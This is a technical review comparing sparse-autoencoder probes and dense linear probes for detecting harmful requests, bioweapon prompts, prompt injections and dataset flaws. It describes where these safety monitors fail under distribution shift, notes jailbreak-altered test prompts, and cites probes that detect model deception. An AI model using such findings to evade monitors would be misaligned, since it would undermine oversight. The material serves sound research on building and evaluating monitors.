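Anthropic's early positive result for SAE probes relied on this coordinate-wise maximum. In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* (October 2024), Bricken, Marcus and colleagues trained classifiers to tell harmful from harmless prompts about biological weapons. They asked readers to treat the work as preliminary, like remarks at a lab meeting.

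The classifiers were trained on synthetic prompts and tested on several other synthetic sets and one set written by people. The SAE probes and dense probes both read the middle layer, and each kind had its own penalty, chosen on validation data. The probes used either the last token or the maximum over the whole prompt. The main tests used an 18-layer model, and a further test used Claude 3 Sonnet with an SAE of a million latents.

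With the maximum over tokens, the SAE probes roughly matched or slightly outperformed the dense probes on synthetic prompts. On the human prompts, the last token worked better than the maximum, and in the Sonnet test the dense probes were slightly ahead. Bricken and colleagues suggest that the maximum may have caused the SAE probe to overfit the synthetic data, because it makes about 100 times as many latents active per prompt. They also report that the maximum improved the dense probes on synthetic data, another exception to the expectation that the maximum suits only latents.

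Bricken and colleagues trained the SAE on text with extra biology, which improved its results on every test set except the human one. They also found that the SAE's training text and the classifier's prompts had to match in whether they labeled the speakers as Human and Assistant. A dense probe can't benefit from these choices in the same way, and a general-purpose SAE might not perform as well.

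Kantamneni and colleagues went back to this result to find out why their own SAE probes did so much worse. They took the maximum of each latent over the text, used 128 latents, and varied what the dense probes could use:

| SAE probes | Dense probes | Datasets won by SAE probes |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | Last token | 2.2% |
| Maximum over the text | Last token | 19.6% |
| Last token or maximum | Last token or attention | 8.7% |

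In the middle row, only the SAE probes had access to the whole text. The result could have been reported as positive for SAEs, but it combines the effect of the latents with the effect of seeing more tokens. In the last row, both the SAE probes and the baseline probes could use the whole text, and validation data determined whether each did.

Kantamneni and colleagues mention a random sample of 60 datasets, but their results table lists 46, and the percentages match 1, 9 and 4 wins out of 46. Five of the eight additional wins therefore disappeared when the dense probes could use the whole text. With so few datasets, a win rate of 8.7% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3% to 20%. Better pooling clearly helped the dense probes, but the exact size of the drop in wins is uncertain.

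Individual datasets show why pooling helps on some tasks and hurts on others. The SAE column below gives the highest test score of six SAE probes, which flatters them a little:

| Task | Dense, last token | Best SAE probe | Dense, attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this place in Manhattan? | 0.780 | 0.805 | 0.872 |
| Is this hate speech? | 0.722 | 0.788 | 0.812 |
| Does this tweet express happiness? | 0.787 | 0.853 | 0.851 |
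| Is this medical text about digestive disease? | 0.618 | 0.686 | 0.655 |
| Are these two sentences logically neutral? | 0.856 | 0.807 | 0.844 |

One text in the Manhattan task is "INWOOD BASKETBALL COURTS". The clue is the neighbourhood's name at the beginning, and the last token has little to do with location. On this task, an SAE probe beats the last-token dense probe but scores 0.067 lower than attention pooling. Hate speech follows the same pattern. The last token is best for classifying whether two sentences are logically neutral, because that depends on how they relate to each other, which the model can compute only after processing both.

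The SAE probes keep a narrow lead on happiness and a clearer one on digestive disease. But on digestive disease, a dense probe given compressed activations from all the tokens side by side scored 0.677, which cuts the SAE lead to 0.009. So even the best case for SAEs in this table depends heavily on the choice of multi-token baseline.

The last comparison may still be slightly unfair to the SAE probes. The dense probes could learn which tokens to weight, while the SAE probes could only take a fixed maximum. Bricken and colleagues had suggested that attention pooling might improve both latents and raw activations. An SAE probe with learned token weights would be a fairer comparison with the attention-pooled dense probe, and might again beat it on some of those datasets.

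Gallifant and colleagues' positive result from 2025 is harder to explain. They gave the two sides unequal tokens, as in the middle row of the win-rate table, but they also used different datasets, which concern safety. They used the entire dictionary instead of a small selection of latents, and set each latent to 1 if it was above a threshold and 0 otherwise. Kantamneni and colleagues tried the same thresholding on their own pooled latents and it made the SAE probes worse, so thresholding alone is unlikely to explain the advantage.

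Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that both studies pooled their latents, so pooling alone can't explain the difference between them. The unequal baseline is an obvious possible explanation, but confirming it would require holding the model, data, latents and classifier fixed and changing only the tokens.

A fair comparison needs four scores for each dataset. Suppose an SAE probe scores 0.85 on the last token and 0.92 on the whole text, and a dense probe scores 0.88 and 0.93. Comparing the whole-text SAE probe with the last-token dense probe gives the SAE probe a lead of 0.04. When both probes read the same tokens, the SAE probe trails by 0.03 on the last token and by 0.01 on the whole text. If Gallifant and colleagues' datasets gave scores like these, the choice of tokens would explain their result. If the SAE probe still led when both probes read the whole text, the explanation would have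 to be the latents, the thresholding or the data.

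## Tests on data unlike the training data

Most comparisons so far tested classifiers on texts from the same source as their training texts. A deployed monitor will also encounter other languages, other writing styles and new kinds of attack. SAE probes might do especially well on such data, because a probe that uses a handful of interpretable latents seems less likely than a dense probe to pick up quirks of the training set.

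### Why a few latents might transfer better

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this idea in 2025. They divide what a probe can learn into noise, spurious correlations and true signal. Noise is specific to the training examples and doesn't help on new text. A spurious correlation holds throughout one source, so it helps on test data from that source but not on data from elsewhere. For example, the harmful prompts in a dataset might be shorter than the harmless ones. True signal predicts the label in data from any source.

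With enough training data, a probe learns to ignore noise but still has no reason to ignore a spurious correlation. Suppose an activation contains two independent quantities, each with a standard deviation of 1 within each class. One is the signal, which is 2 higher in positives than in negatives in every source. The other is an accidental clue, which is 1 higher in positives in the training source. With plenty of data, logistic regression gives the signal twice the weight of the clue. These are the AUROCs of that probe and of one that uses only the signal:

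| Probe | Training source | New source without the clue | New source with the clue reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal and clue | 0.943 | 0.897 | 0.829 |
| Signal only | 0.921 | 0.921 | 0.921 |

Researchers hoped that a sparse SAE probe would behave like the probe in the second row. This requires the concept to be a simple combination of a few ideas that the model represents, and the SAE to have a latent for each of them. The selection rule must also pick these latents over the ones for accidental clues, and the latents must respond to the same ideas in the new data.

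Sparsity doesn't ensure that a probe selects the right latent. If the clue were 2.5 higher in the training positives, a probe limited to one latent would choose the clue over the signal. It would score 0.961 on ordinary test data and 0.5 in a source without the clue. A dense probe would use both and still score 0.811 in that source. Smith and colleagues recognised this problem after their experiment, noting that the dictionary may represent spurious patterns just as well as true ones.

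### Google DeepMind's test on harmful requests

Smith and colleagues trained probes to detect harmful user requests. The label depended only on the request, so a harmful prompt counted as positive even if a jailbreak made the model comply. The harmful training prompts came from HarmBench and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions. The shifted test set came from different sources and included harmless prompts that look toxic.

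They also altered many of the prompts. They added jailbreaks, mostly role-play instructions, to some harmful requests, and the shifted set used jailbreaks that were absent from training. Other alterations made a harmful-looking text harmless, for example by asking only how many words it contained. The shifted set used different alterations of this kind, such as asking for synonyms of the key words. In total, there were 4,046 training, 1,014 validation and 3,850 shifted examples.

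The probes read layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma-2-9B. The dense probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on both training and validation data and 0.999 on the shifted set. The best single latent did much worse and couldn't fit the training data. Probes with 2 to 50 latents did better. Five latents closed most of the gap, and with about 20 the probe was nearly perfect on data like its training data. But these probes lost more accuracy than the dense probe on the shifted set, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Choosing the latents with an L1 penalty instead of by difference in means gave similar results.

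The team suspected that their SAEs were at a disadvantage because the original Gemma Scope SAEs for the chat model had been trained on web-style text formatted as user prompts, not on the model's own replies. They therefore trained new SAEs on chat data and finetuned the original ones on it. Both approaches helped by about the same amount, but finetuning closed only about half the gap to the dense probe. Adding the probe's training prompts to the finetuning data made no clear difference.

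Another test shows that the small number of latents was not the only problem. The team trained a dense probe on the SAE's reconstruction of each activation, which draws on every active latent. These are the resulting losses in AUROC compared with a probe on the original activation:

| SAE | Loss on ordinary test data | Loss on shifted data |
|---|---|---|
| Original Gemma Scope | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
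| Finetuned on chat | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

The loss from using SAE reconstructions instead of the original activations was 16 to 27 times larger on shifted data than on ordinary data. A plausible explanation is that the SAE discards some of the true signal, and spurious correlations make up for it as long as the data come from the same source as the training data. If the test had used only ordinary data, the reconstructions would have looked almost as good as the original activations.

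The dense probe scored 0.999, so no SAE probe could have beaten it by more than about 0.001, and the only possible results were a loss or a practical tie. The k-sparse probes did get worse under a shift that barely affected the dense probe, but that is little evidence about how they would compare under shifts that do hurt dense probes. The experiment doesn't rule out, for example, that an SAE probe would score 0.90 under a different shift that reduced the dense probe to 0.80.

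Smith and colleagues tried to avoid an easy test by keeping weaker jailbreaks for training. They also used SAE latents to find and remove some accidental differences between the two training sources, which probably made the task easier for the dense probe as well. Training on fewer examples, or measuring detection at a very low false alarm rate, might have made a difference between the probes easier to see.

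They also cite other negative results, including one from the safety organisation Apollo Research, which found that linear probes beat SAE probes at detecting deceptive behaviour.

### Latents that don't follow the concept

Kantamneni and colleagues compared logistic regression with one SAE probe on eight datasets that differed from the training data, using 300 test examples from each. Three datasets were translations into another language. Three were about historical figures, with names altered or real people replaced by cartoon characters. The last two were deliberately extreme versions of tests for grammar and logical entailment. The SAE probe often generalised worse than logistic regression.

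One of the translated tasks was to detect the phrase "living room". A single latent achieved an AUROC of 0.99 in English but only 0.64 in French. A follow-up test with translations of the phrase into 15 languages showed that the latent was most active on the English version and completely inactive on the French one. Its automatic description mentioned living rooms and parlours in houses, but did not indicate that it depended on the language.

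The latent failed because it was narrower than the concept. It did detect living rooms in English rather than an accidental clue, so someone using descriptions to screen out spurious latents would have kept it.

Kantamneni and colleagues tried that kind of inspection on three tasks where the SAE probe transferred badly. They had a language model rank the top eight latents by how relevant their descriptions were. Keeping only the top-ranked latent raised AUROC on the shifted data by 0.024 for "living room" and by 0.052 for logical entailment, but pruning failed on a task about politicians. These gains are small compared with the drop caused by the shift. They also depended on telling the ranking model what the shift would be, information the dense probe did not have.

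Choosing a different latent from those eight could not have made the "living room" probe work well on the French texts. The best of them there, whose description referred to laboratory materials, scored only 0.648, compared with 0.99 for the leading latent in English. A combination of latents might have done better than any single one.

In other cases, the dictionary contains suitable latents but the selection rule doesn't pick them. Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, looked for latents that indicate whether a question can be answered from the information given. They used five datasets: two with questions about passages, one with yes-or-no questions, one with equations that sometimes contain an unknown variable, and one with questions about people who may or may not be famous. They chose single latents using 2,000 examples from SQuAD, one of the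 passage datasets, and tested them on the other four.

On SQuAD itself, the best latents at layer 31 had an accuracy of about 0.8 and the dense probe about 0.9. Neither method was consistently better on the other datasets. Both did well on the equations. A few latents matched the dense probe on the other passage dataset and did well on the celebrity questions, where the dense probe did badly. The latents did poorly on the yes-or-no questions.

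At layer 20, the dictionary had good latents for the yes-or-no questions, the equations and the celebrities, but they were not the ones selected using SQuAD. Finding them required labels from the new datasets, which someone preparing for an unknown shift wouldn't have. Combining several of the SQuAD latents improved accuracy on SQuAD but did not beat the best single latent on the other datasets.

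When Heindrich and colleagues trained on the yes-or-no dataset instead, results could become much worse for both methods. Every unanswerable example in that dataset paired a question with the wrong passage, so a classifier could learn to recognise mismatched text without learning other ways a question can be unanswerable.

### Two results in favour of latents

Bricken and colleagues had found the opposite in their experiments on biological weapons. They translated one of their synthetic test sets into languages such as Korean and Hebrew and converted prompts into encodings such as base64. On these prompts, the SAE probe had an AUROC of 0.96 and the dense probe had 0.90, a larger gap than on the original versions.

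Several differences from the "living room" experiment could explain this. Bricken and colleagues trained their SAE on a mixture that was 90% biology text, which may have given it latents for dangerous biology that an SAE trained on general text would lack. They also used many latents to detect a broad topic, whereas the "living room" task depended on a particular phrase. A model may represent a topic similarly across languages even if it represents an English phrase separately from its French translation.

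The kind of shift also matters. Translating a prompt changes its wording but not its content, so if harmless prompts in the synthetic data tend to ask for certain things, their Korean translations do too. An SAE probe that relied on such an accidental pattern would keep its advantage after translation but lose it on prompts from a different source. On the prompts written by people, which tested this, the SAE probe had no clear advantage.

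The probes also used different penalties, L1 for latents and L2 for raw activations. An L1 penalty might transfer better for reasons unrelated to the latents. Separating these explanations would require repeating the translation test while changing one thing at a time, starting with a general-purpose SAE and a dense probe that uses attention pooling.

Goodfire, which develops interpretability tools, reports a second result that favours SAE probes. *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* describes its probes that detect personal information for the AI agents of Rakuten, a Japanese technology company. According to Goodfire, SAE probes generalised from synthetic to real data much better than other probes. Bricken and colleagues' SAE probes had shown no clear advantage on this kind of shift, so the two positive results don't point to one type of shift that reliably favours SAEs.

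### Leaving out whole datasets

A single shifted dataset can favour either method by chance, so a more thorough test uses many. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) collected about 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets of harmless prompts and attacks on language models, and merged two datasets because they were so similar. Fomin then trained classifiers on 16 of the resulting 17 datasets and tested them on the one left out, repeating this until each had been left out once.

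On Llama-3.1-8B, the dense probe had an AUROC of 0.996 under ordinary cross-validation, but only 0.912 when the test dataset was missing from training. The SAE probe scored 0.838 in the harder test. Unlike Google DeepMind's experiment, this one left plenty of room for an SAE probe to win. The accuracies on three models show that the result varied:

| Model | Dense probe | SAE probe |
|---|---|---|
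| Llama-3.1-8B | 81.8% | 74.5% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 83.0% | 81.2% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 68.3% | 76.2% |

The reversal on Gemma may be due more to thresholds than to latents. The dense probe's AUROC there was 0.920, slightly higher than on Llama-3.1-8B, although its accuracy was 13.5 points lower. It must have ranked the prompts fairly well but put many of them on the wrong side of the threshold. The SAE probe may have had a better-placed threshold without ranking the prompts any better. A shift in the data can make the threshold less suitable, the ranking less accurate, or both, so a comparison needs AUROC and accuracy for each method.

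The dense probe's 7.4-point lead on Llama-3.1-8B also comes mostly from one dataset. The SAE probe was more accurate on 9 of the 17 datasets, and its largest loss was on BIPIA, a set of emails, code and tables that mostly contain hidden instructions. Its accuracy there was 26.1%, compared with 63.1% for the dense probe. BIPIA has 15,000 prompts, more than any other dataset, and accounts for about 72% of the overall gap. Without it, the dense probe's lead would be 2.4 points.

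The confidence intervals for the two AUROCs are narrow (0.911 to 0.915 for the dense probe and 0.836 to 0.841 for the SAE probe) because they were calculated as if all 105,000 prompts were independent. The evidence about which probe would do better on an 18th dataset is the 17 per-dataset differences in accuracy. These favour the dense probe by 4.1 points on average, but their standard deviation is 10.6, which gives a paired t of 1.6, too small to rule out chance.

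The dense probe used layer 31 and the SAE probe used layer 27, the deepest layer with an available SAE. This difference doesn't explain the gap in their results, because a dense probe at layer 27 had an accuracy of 82.3%, slightly better than at layer 31.

Fomin also tested how well a classifier could identify the dataset a prompt came from. It was right 96.6% of the time using latents and 86.4% using raw activations from the same layer. There are 32 times as many latents as raw coordinates, which may make the task easier with latents. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that latents leave out accidental patterns.

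To identify latents that depend on particular datasets, Fomin compared each latent's weight in the full classifier with its weight after removing one dataset:

retention = smallest value of (weight without a dataset / weight with all datasets)

For example, if a latent's weight is 0.8 with all the datasets and falls to 0.1 when one of them is missing, its retention is 0.125. Of the 50 latents with the largest weights on each model, 14 had a retention below 0.5 on Llama-3.1-8B and 22 did on Gemma. The cut-off is arbitrary. On Llama, the share below it is 28% at 0.5, 14% at 0.3 and 56% at 0.7.

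Removing these latents barely helped. On Llama, AUROC fell by 0.001 because other latents compensated, and on Gemma, accuracy rose by 0.7 points. Fomin also removed the 16 directions in Llama's raw activations that best distinguished the datasets, and accuracy fell by 1.75 points, whereas removing 16 random directions had almost no effect. The directions that distinguish the datasets apparently also help to detect attacks.

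### Choosing settings for an unknown shift

Ordinary validation data can't show which settings will work best after a shift. In the example with a signal and a clue, the probe that uses both scores 0.943 on validation data from the training source, while the one that uses only the signal scores 0.921. Choosing by validation score would therefore select the probe that uses both, and a larger validation set would only make that choice more certain, even though the signal-only probe is better in both of the new sources.

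The same problem affects the choice of latents, layer, pooling rule and penalty. In Bricken and colleagues' first experiment, synthetic validation data would have favoured taking the maximum over tokens, but using the last token worked better on prompts written by people. On Fomin's held-out datasets, the accuracy of a dense probe on Llama-3.1-8B ranged from 71.6% at layer 19 to 82.3% at layer 27. Neighbouring layers had seemed to perform about equally well in earlier tests on data like the training data, so a layer chosen on such data could be much less accurate than another on unfamiliar data.

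One solution is to fix the settings in advance. This is why Kantamneni and colleagues dropped the quiver test for shifted data and used a single SAE, which they chose because descriptions of its latents were available. However, this may not have been the best SAE probe they could have built.

If researchers have labelled data from several sources, they can also validate on data unlike the training data. Suppose there are four sources, A to D, and D is kept for testing. For each combination of settings, researchers train on A and B and validate on C, then repeat the process with A and then B as the validation source. They choose the settings with the best average, retrain on A, B and C together, and test once on D. Both kinds of probe should go through the same procedure, and any selection of latents should be part of it.

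Repeating this with every source as the test set is practical for small classifiers. With 17 sources, each combination of settings needs 17 × 16 = 272 training runs, and Fomin reports that a logistic regression takes only minutes. The choice of settings is still noisy because it depends on an average over 16 sources rather than thousands of independent texts, so it makes sense to compare a few quite different settings rather than hundreds of similar ones.

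The held-out sources must also differ enough from the rest. Fomin's probe detected 71.1% of direct harmful requests when one of the two datasets of such requests was missing from training, but only 44.6% when both were missing. Holding out one dataset therefore overstated how well the probe would handle a new category of attack. A developer who expects new categories should also hold out whole categories during validation.

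Sometimes the simplest solution is to label a few examples from the new source and use them to help choose the settings or threshold for every method. The comparison then no longer measures performance on a completely unknown shift.

### New combinations of familiar concepts

In all these tests, the new data differed from the training data in many ways at once. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) studies a more controlled shift, in which the same concepts appear in new combinations. The paper argues that both linear probes and SAEs can fail under this shift when a model represents more concepts than its activations have dimensions.

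A small example shows why. Suppose activations have two dimensions and the model represents three concepts, with directions 120 degrees apart:

concept 1: (1, 0)

concept 2: (−0.5, 0.87)

concept 3: (−0.5, −0.87)

Each text contains two of the concepts in varying strengths, and its activation is the sum of their directions multiplied by those strengths. The training texts contain either concepts 1 and 2 or concepts 2 and 3, and the probe has to detect concept 1. Weights of (0.87, 0.5) separate the classes perfectly, because they give

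score = 0.87 × (strength of concept 1 − strength of concept 3)

Concept 2 has no effect on the score. Every positive in the training data scores above zero and every negative below it. But in a new text that contains concepts 1 and 3, the probe detects concept 1 only if concept 1 is stronger than concept 3. If their strengths are independent and follow the same distribution, the probe misses concept 1 in half of these texts.

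A method that uses the three directions and the fact that each text contains only two concepts can still recover the right answer, because each pair of concepts occupies its own third of the plane. Real activations have thousands of dimensions, so any two concepts usually interfere much less, but there may also be many more concepts.

In synthetic experiments with up to 10,000 concepts, Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested a method that was given the true concept directions and searched separately for the few concepts that best explained each activation. It detected the target concept in new combinations with an accuracy of about 0.97, so the activations still contained information about the concept. SAE latents gave no consistent advantage over a linear probe on the activations.

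The main problem was that the SAEs had learned the wrong directions. Keeping the SAE's dictionary but replacing its encoder with the slower search did not significantly improve the results. An older method of learning the dictionary did better with up to 500 concepts, reaching an accuracy of 0.92 on new combinations compared with 0.83 for the linear probe, but it fell behind the probe with many more concepts.

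They also tested the older method on real activations from Gemma-2-2B, using eight text classification datasets. It averaged 95.8% accuracy, compared with 95.6% for a probe on raw activations and 94.6% for one on SAE latents. The test data resembled the training data, because no public benchmark holds out known combinations of concepts in natural text. It is therefore still unclear how much of the SAE probes' difficulty with real distribution shifts comes from new combinations of concepts.

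## Whether simple probes can also reveal flaws in a dataset

Even when SAE probes are no more accurate than dense ones, they might be easier to understand. A person can look up what each latent responds to and spot accidental clues before they cause errors on new data. Bricken and colleagues argued in 2024 that latents seemed particularly well suited to finding such clues. They thought individual neurons were probably the next best option, though harder to interpret, and noted that word counts miss abstract patterns. But a claim that SAE probes are easier to understand needs a baseline, just as a claim about accuracy does, and the most obvious baseline is inspecting the dense probe itself rather than neurons or word counts.

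### How to read a dense probe

The weights of a dense probe are thousands of numbers with no obvious meaning, but the probe can score any token in any text. To find out what their probes had learned, Kantamneni and colleagues ran the language model over part of the Pile, a large public collection of text, computed w · x + b at every token, and looked at which tokens scored highest. People usually interpret latents in much the same way. Subhash and Josh say that Neel Nanda, a co-author, suggested the check on the probes as a sanity check and that they were surprised it worked.

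Most of the computation goes into running the language model over the text. Once the activations are stored, each later probe needs only one dot product per token. Kantamneni and colleagues averaged the scores for each distinct token and listed only tokens that occurred at least ten times, so that a single unusual occurrence could not put a token at the top. The lowest scores are also worth reading because they show which tokens push the probe toward the negative class.

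### Full stops in AI-written text

One of the 113 datasets is for classifying texts as written by a human or by ChatGPT. A single latent reached an AUROC of 0.82 on it. The latent's automatic description was "statistical or numerical data and measurements", but Kantamneni and colleagues saw that it was mostly active on full stops and other punctuation. Since their probes used only the last token, they checked how the texts ended and found that the AI texts ended in a full stop more often than the human texts, which more often ended in a space.

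A latent can get a respectable score from a crude clue like this without detecting anything about how ChatGPT writes. A latent that is either on or off reaches an AUROC of 0.82 if the share of texts on which it is active differs by 64 percentage points between the two classes.

Logistic regression on the raw activations led to the same discovery. Across 2.8 million tokens of the Pile, most of the ten tokens with the highest average scores were punctuation, usually including a full stop. The marker that opens each text came first and the letter Q came third, so a reader had to ignore some distractions, as with the latent's description.

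Some dataset flaws can be found without a probe. One latent, supposedly for mathematical or programming notation, had AUROCs of 0.988 to 0.991 on three tasks about news articles. It also separated short texts from long ones perfectly, and Kantamneni and colleagues concluded that it was tracking length. Comparing the average length of texts in the two classes would have revealed this in seconds, and tabulating the last character of each text would have revealed the full stops, but someone has to think of running these checks.

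### Wrong labels in a grammar dataset

Inspecting a classifier can also expose bad labels. CoLA is a dataset of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent with an AUROC of 0.76 that seemed to be active on ungrammatical text. When it was active on a sentence labelled as grammatical, the label often looked wrong, as with "An example of these substances be tobacco." They later found that logistic regression also revealed the bad labels, and both methods ranked this sentence among the five most suspicious.

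To check CoLA's labels, Subhash and Josh asked three language models to judge 1,000 sentences and took the majority vote, which disagreed with 25% of the labels. The true error rate is probably lower. When CoLA's creators asked five linguistics PhD students to do the same job, the students' combined verdict disagreed with 13%. Subhash and Josh explain in their original post that their instructions to the language models also required correct punctuation, and that the results were sensitive to how the instructions were worded. Some of the disputed sentences may be grammatical but badly punctuated.

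The latent also makes mistakes. Another of its five most suspicious sentences was "Gilgamesh wanted to seduce Ishtar, and seduce Ishtar he did", which is old-fashioned but correct English. The latent may partly respond to unusual word order.

Kantamneni and colleagues then trained classifiers on the original labels and tested them against the panel's verdicts on new sentences. Logistic regression, an SAE probe with 128 latents and the single latent were all roughly 75% accurate, about the same as the original labels. On the disputed sentences alone, the single latent did best and logistic regression did much worse than either SAE method. Subhash and Josh attribute this to the fact that a single latent can't overfit to wrong labels, because it has no other features to fit them with.

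This is the best result for SAEs among these cases, but testing only on disputed sentences rewards a classifier for contradicting the labels. A copy of the original labels would score 0% there, and a coin toss would score 50%. Suppose a quarter of the sentences are disputed. If logistic regression is right on 90% of the undisputed sentences and 30% of the disputed ones, and the latent is right on 80% and 60%, both are 75% accurate overall, even though the latent scores twice as high on the disputed sentences.

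In this example, logistic regression contradicts the label on 15% of all sentences and the latent on 30%. For both, half of these contradictions are correct. This is true of any classifier exactly as accurate as the labels, since it must contradict as many wrong labels as correct ones. The latent finds twice as many bad labels, but someone has to check twice as many sentences, and a dense probe with a different threshold might find just as many. A fairer test would rank the sentences by how strongly each method's score contradicts the label, then count the bad labels in each method's first 100.

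That test should also include methods designed for the purpose. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) uses an ordinary classifier's predicted probabilities to estimate how many labels are wrong. It then selects that many examples, starting with the lowest margins:

margin = probability of the given label − highest probability of any other label

For instance, logistic regression gave "Rub the cloth on the baby torn" a 93.3% probability of being ungrammatical, although CoLA labels it as grammatical. The sentence's margin is 0.067 − 0.933 = −0.87, so it would be near the top of the list.

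### Question marks and formatting instructions

Smith and colleagues found a flaw in an early version of their data on harmful requests. One of the latents that best separated the harmful HarmBench prompts from the harmless Alpaca ones seemed to respond to question marks. Alpaca contained questions, while every harmful prompt was an instruction. They also found differences in formatting, such as prompts that ended in brackets, and removed them.

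The team doubts that it would have noticed the missing questions with linear probes alone, unless someone had read through the prompts. But it suspects that running the dense probe over a large body of text, which it had not tried, would also have revealed the problem. A word-count classifier might have revealed it too, if it counted punctuation.

The flaw that Bricken and colleagues found in their bioweapons data was less obvious. Their classifier treated one latent as strong evidence that a prompt was harmless, but this latent was active on instructions about academic formatting, such as "use 2000 words and italics for headers". In three of the synthetic datasets, it was active on 10% to 15% of prompts, most of them harmless. Because the instructions were worded in many ways, counting individual words might have given only a hint of the pattern. Reading a dense probe's highest-scoring passages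 might have shown it more clearly, but reading single tokens probably would not have been enough.

When Bricken and colleagues removed the latent and retrained the classifier, it performed worse on most of the synthetic datasets and about the same on prompts written by people. Several of the synthetic test sets contained the same accidental pattern, so the drop doesn't mean that removing the latent was a mistake. Researchers should test any such repair on data without the flaw. Otherwise, the flawed classifier will look better.

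### Credit for cleaning the data

Smith and colleagues had already used SAE latents to clean their data, so the dense probe's near-perfect score on shifted data is partly due to the SAE. If the question marks had stayed in the data, the dense probe might have learned that questions are harmless and then missed harmful ones. The team acknowledges that this slightly biases the comparison against SAEs. But it would be wrong to credit SAEs with the whole benefit of cleaning, because another method might have found the same flaws.

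To separate the two, researchers could train both probes on the raw data, on data cleaned with the help of latents, and on data cleaned with the help of a dense probe. They would then test everything on the same new data from other sources. The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Training data | Dense probe AUROC | SAE probe AUROC | Time spent finding flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
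| Raw | 0.88 | 0.87 | none |
| Cleaned using latents | 0.97 | 0.94 | 1 hour |
| Cleaned using the dense probe | 0.96 | 0.93 | 3 hours |

A study that reported only the second row would show the dense probe ahead by 0.03 and leave out the SAE's contribution. The dense probe scored 0.09 higher in the second row than in the first because the data had been cleaned with latents. Cleaning with the dense probe would have achieved 0.08 of that gain, so the SAE added 0.01 and saved two hours. With results like these, it would make sense to clean the data with latents and use a dense probe as the detector.

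Different people would have to do the two searches, because someone who has already found the question marks can't forget about them. Several people per method would be better, since one person may just be good at spotting patterns. The recorded time should include setting up the tools and, if no SAE is available, training one.

A control that removes flaws without identifying them would also help. *Judging by the Cover* (2026) describes one called AFLite, which trains many linear classifiers on fixed text representations and repeatedly discards the examples that are easiest to predict. If the probes improved as much after AFLite as after a fix based on understanding the flaw, fixing the flaw would not have required understanding it.

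Researchers could also plant flaws so they know what there is to find. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025) added ten texts with unusual combinations, such as Croatian with many emojis, to 990 ordinary ones. They recovered the combinations by searching for latents that occurred together. A language model asked to find correlations in the same texts was unreliable, and its answers changed when the texts were shuffled. The study did not try a dense probe.

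### What remains in favour of SAEs

The first advantage is convenience. Neuronpedia, a public website, already has descriptions and example texts for many latents, and Subhash and Josh found using it considerably easier than building the equivalent for a dense probe. They suggest that SAEs might win a benchmark that required a lot of interpretability work in a short time. Part of this advantage comes from the website rather than the SAEs, and someone could build a similar tool for dense probes. Smith and colleagues also point out that an SAE for one model can help debug a dataset meant for another.

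The punctuation latent shows that ready-made descriptions still need checking. Jiang and colleagues wrote new descriptions for the top 200 latents before using them to compare the outputs of different models. Even including the new descriptions, their approach cost between an eighth and a half as much as having a language model do the whole comparison.

An accurate description may also fail to reveal that a latent is a shortcut. Of the 14 latents that Fomin flagged on Llama-3.1-8B as dependent on particular datasets, six were at least 1.5 times as likely to be active on attacks as on harmless prompts, so they would have looked like sensible evidence of an attack. One of these six kept only 3% of its weight when one dataset was left out of training.

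The second advantage is that an SAE probe can show several patterns separately, whereas a dense probe adds them into one score. Suppose a dense probe gives punctuation three times as much weight as a formatting clue. The top of a list ranked by that score will be full of punctuation, and a reader may never reach the formatting clue. Subhash and Josh expect the dense method to fail on some datasets for this reason. An SAE probe shows all the important latents at once, but a researcher using a dense probe would have to balance the data on punctuation, retrain the probe and read it again, then repeat this for every other pattern.

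Such a breakdown can be easy to read. Bricken and colleagues, for example, trained a small decision tree that used three latents: one active on mentions of dangerous pathogens, one on how to aerosolise something, and one on how to keep a pathogen viable. Such trees were less accurate than logistic regression but more accurate than trees built on raw activations, though raw coordinates are a weak baseline here. Neurons are a better one, although *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) found a random sample of them significantly less interpretable than a random sample of latents.

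It is also possible to get several named patterns without an SAE. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) have a language model propose patterns as short pieces of code, such as a check for the word "never". They keep the patterns that predict a label in two separate parts of the data. Another language model then edits texts to remove each pattern without changing their meaning, which shows whether the classifier relied on it. In a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, one classifier relied on nine of the ten patterns tested and another on six. These edits reveal more than a latent's description does, because a classifier doesn't always use the patterns in its data. But the method can find only patterns that can be written as simple rules about the text.

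SAEs have their clearest advantage when there are no labels. A dense probe can't be the baseline there, because it needs two groups of texts to separate. *Position* (2025) similarly argues that SAEs are better suited to discovering unknown concepts than to detecting known ones. Jiang and colleagues searched the training data of Tulu-3, an open language model, for pairs of latents that tended to occur together, one in the prompt and one in the response. They found that responses to mathematical prompts often included the phrase "I hope it is correct", a link that their language-model baseline missed. Tulu-3 had learned to use the phrase, and sometimes did so when answering coding questions too.

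## What a loss to a simple probe shows about sparse autoencoders

An SAE can help people explore a dataset even if its latents match the model's concepts only roughly. How well they match is a separate question, and some researchers treat lost comparisons with dense probes as evidence that the match is poor. Their argument has five steps:

1. The language model represents the concept that the labels describe.
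2. A good dictionary has one latent, or a few, for that concept.
3. A classifier restricted to those latents should do at least as well as a dense probe, especially when data are scarce or unfamiliar.
4. SAE probes usually do worse.
5. The dictionary is therefore poor.

The fourth step has plenty of support by now, but the conclusion follows only if the first three hold.

### Where the argument can fail

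A dense probe's success shows that some weighted sum of the activation's coordinates predicts the labels, but the model might still have no single concept that matches them. Smith and colleagues raise this possibility for their test on harmful requests, where the label could be a blend of many concepts or depend on the values of whoever set the labelling rules. A dense probe can fit such a blend, but a few latents can't, however good the dictionary is. They add that the dense probe's strong performance on new kinds of data would be surprising if the label were that arbitrary.

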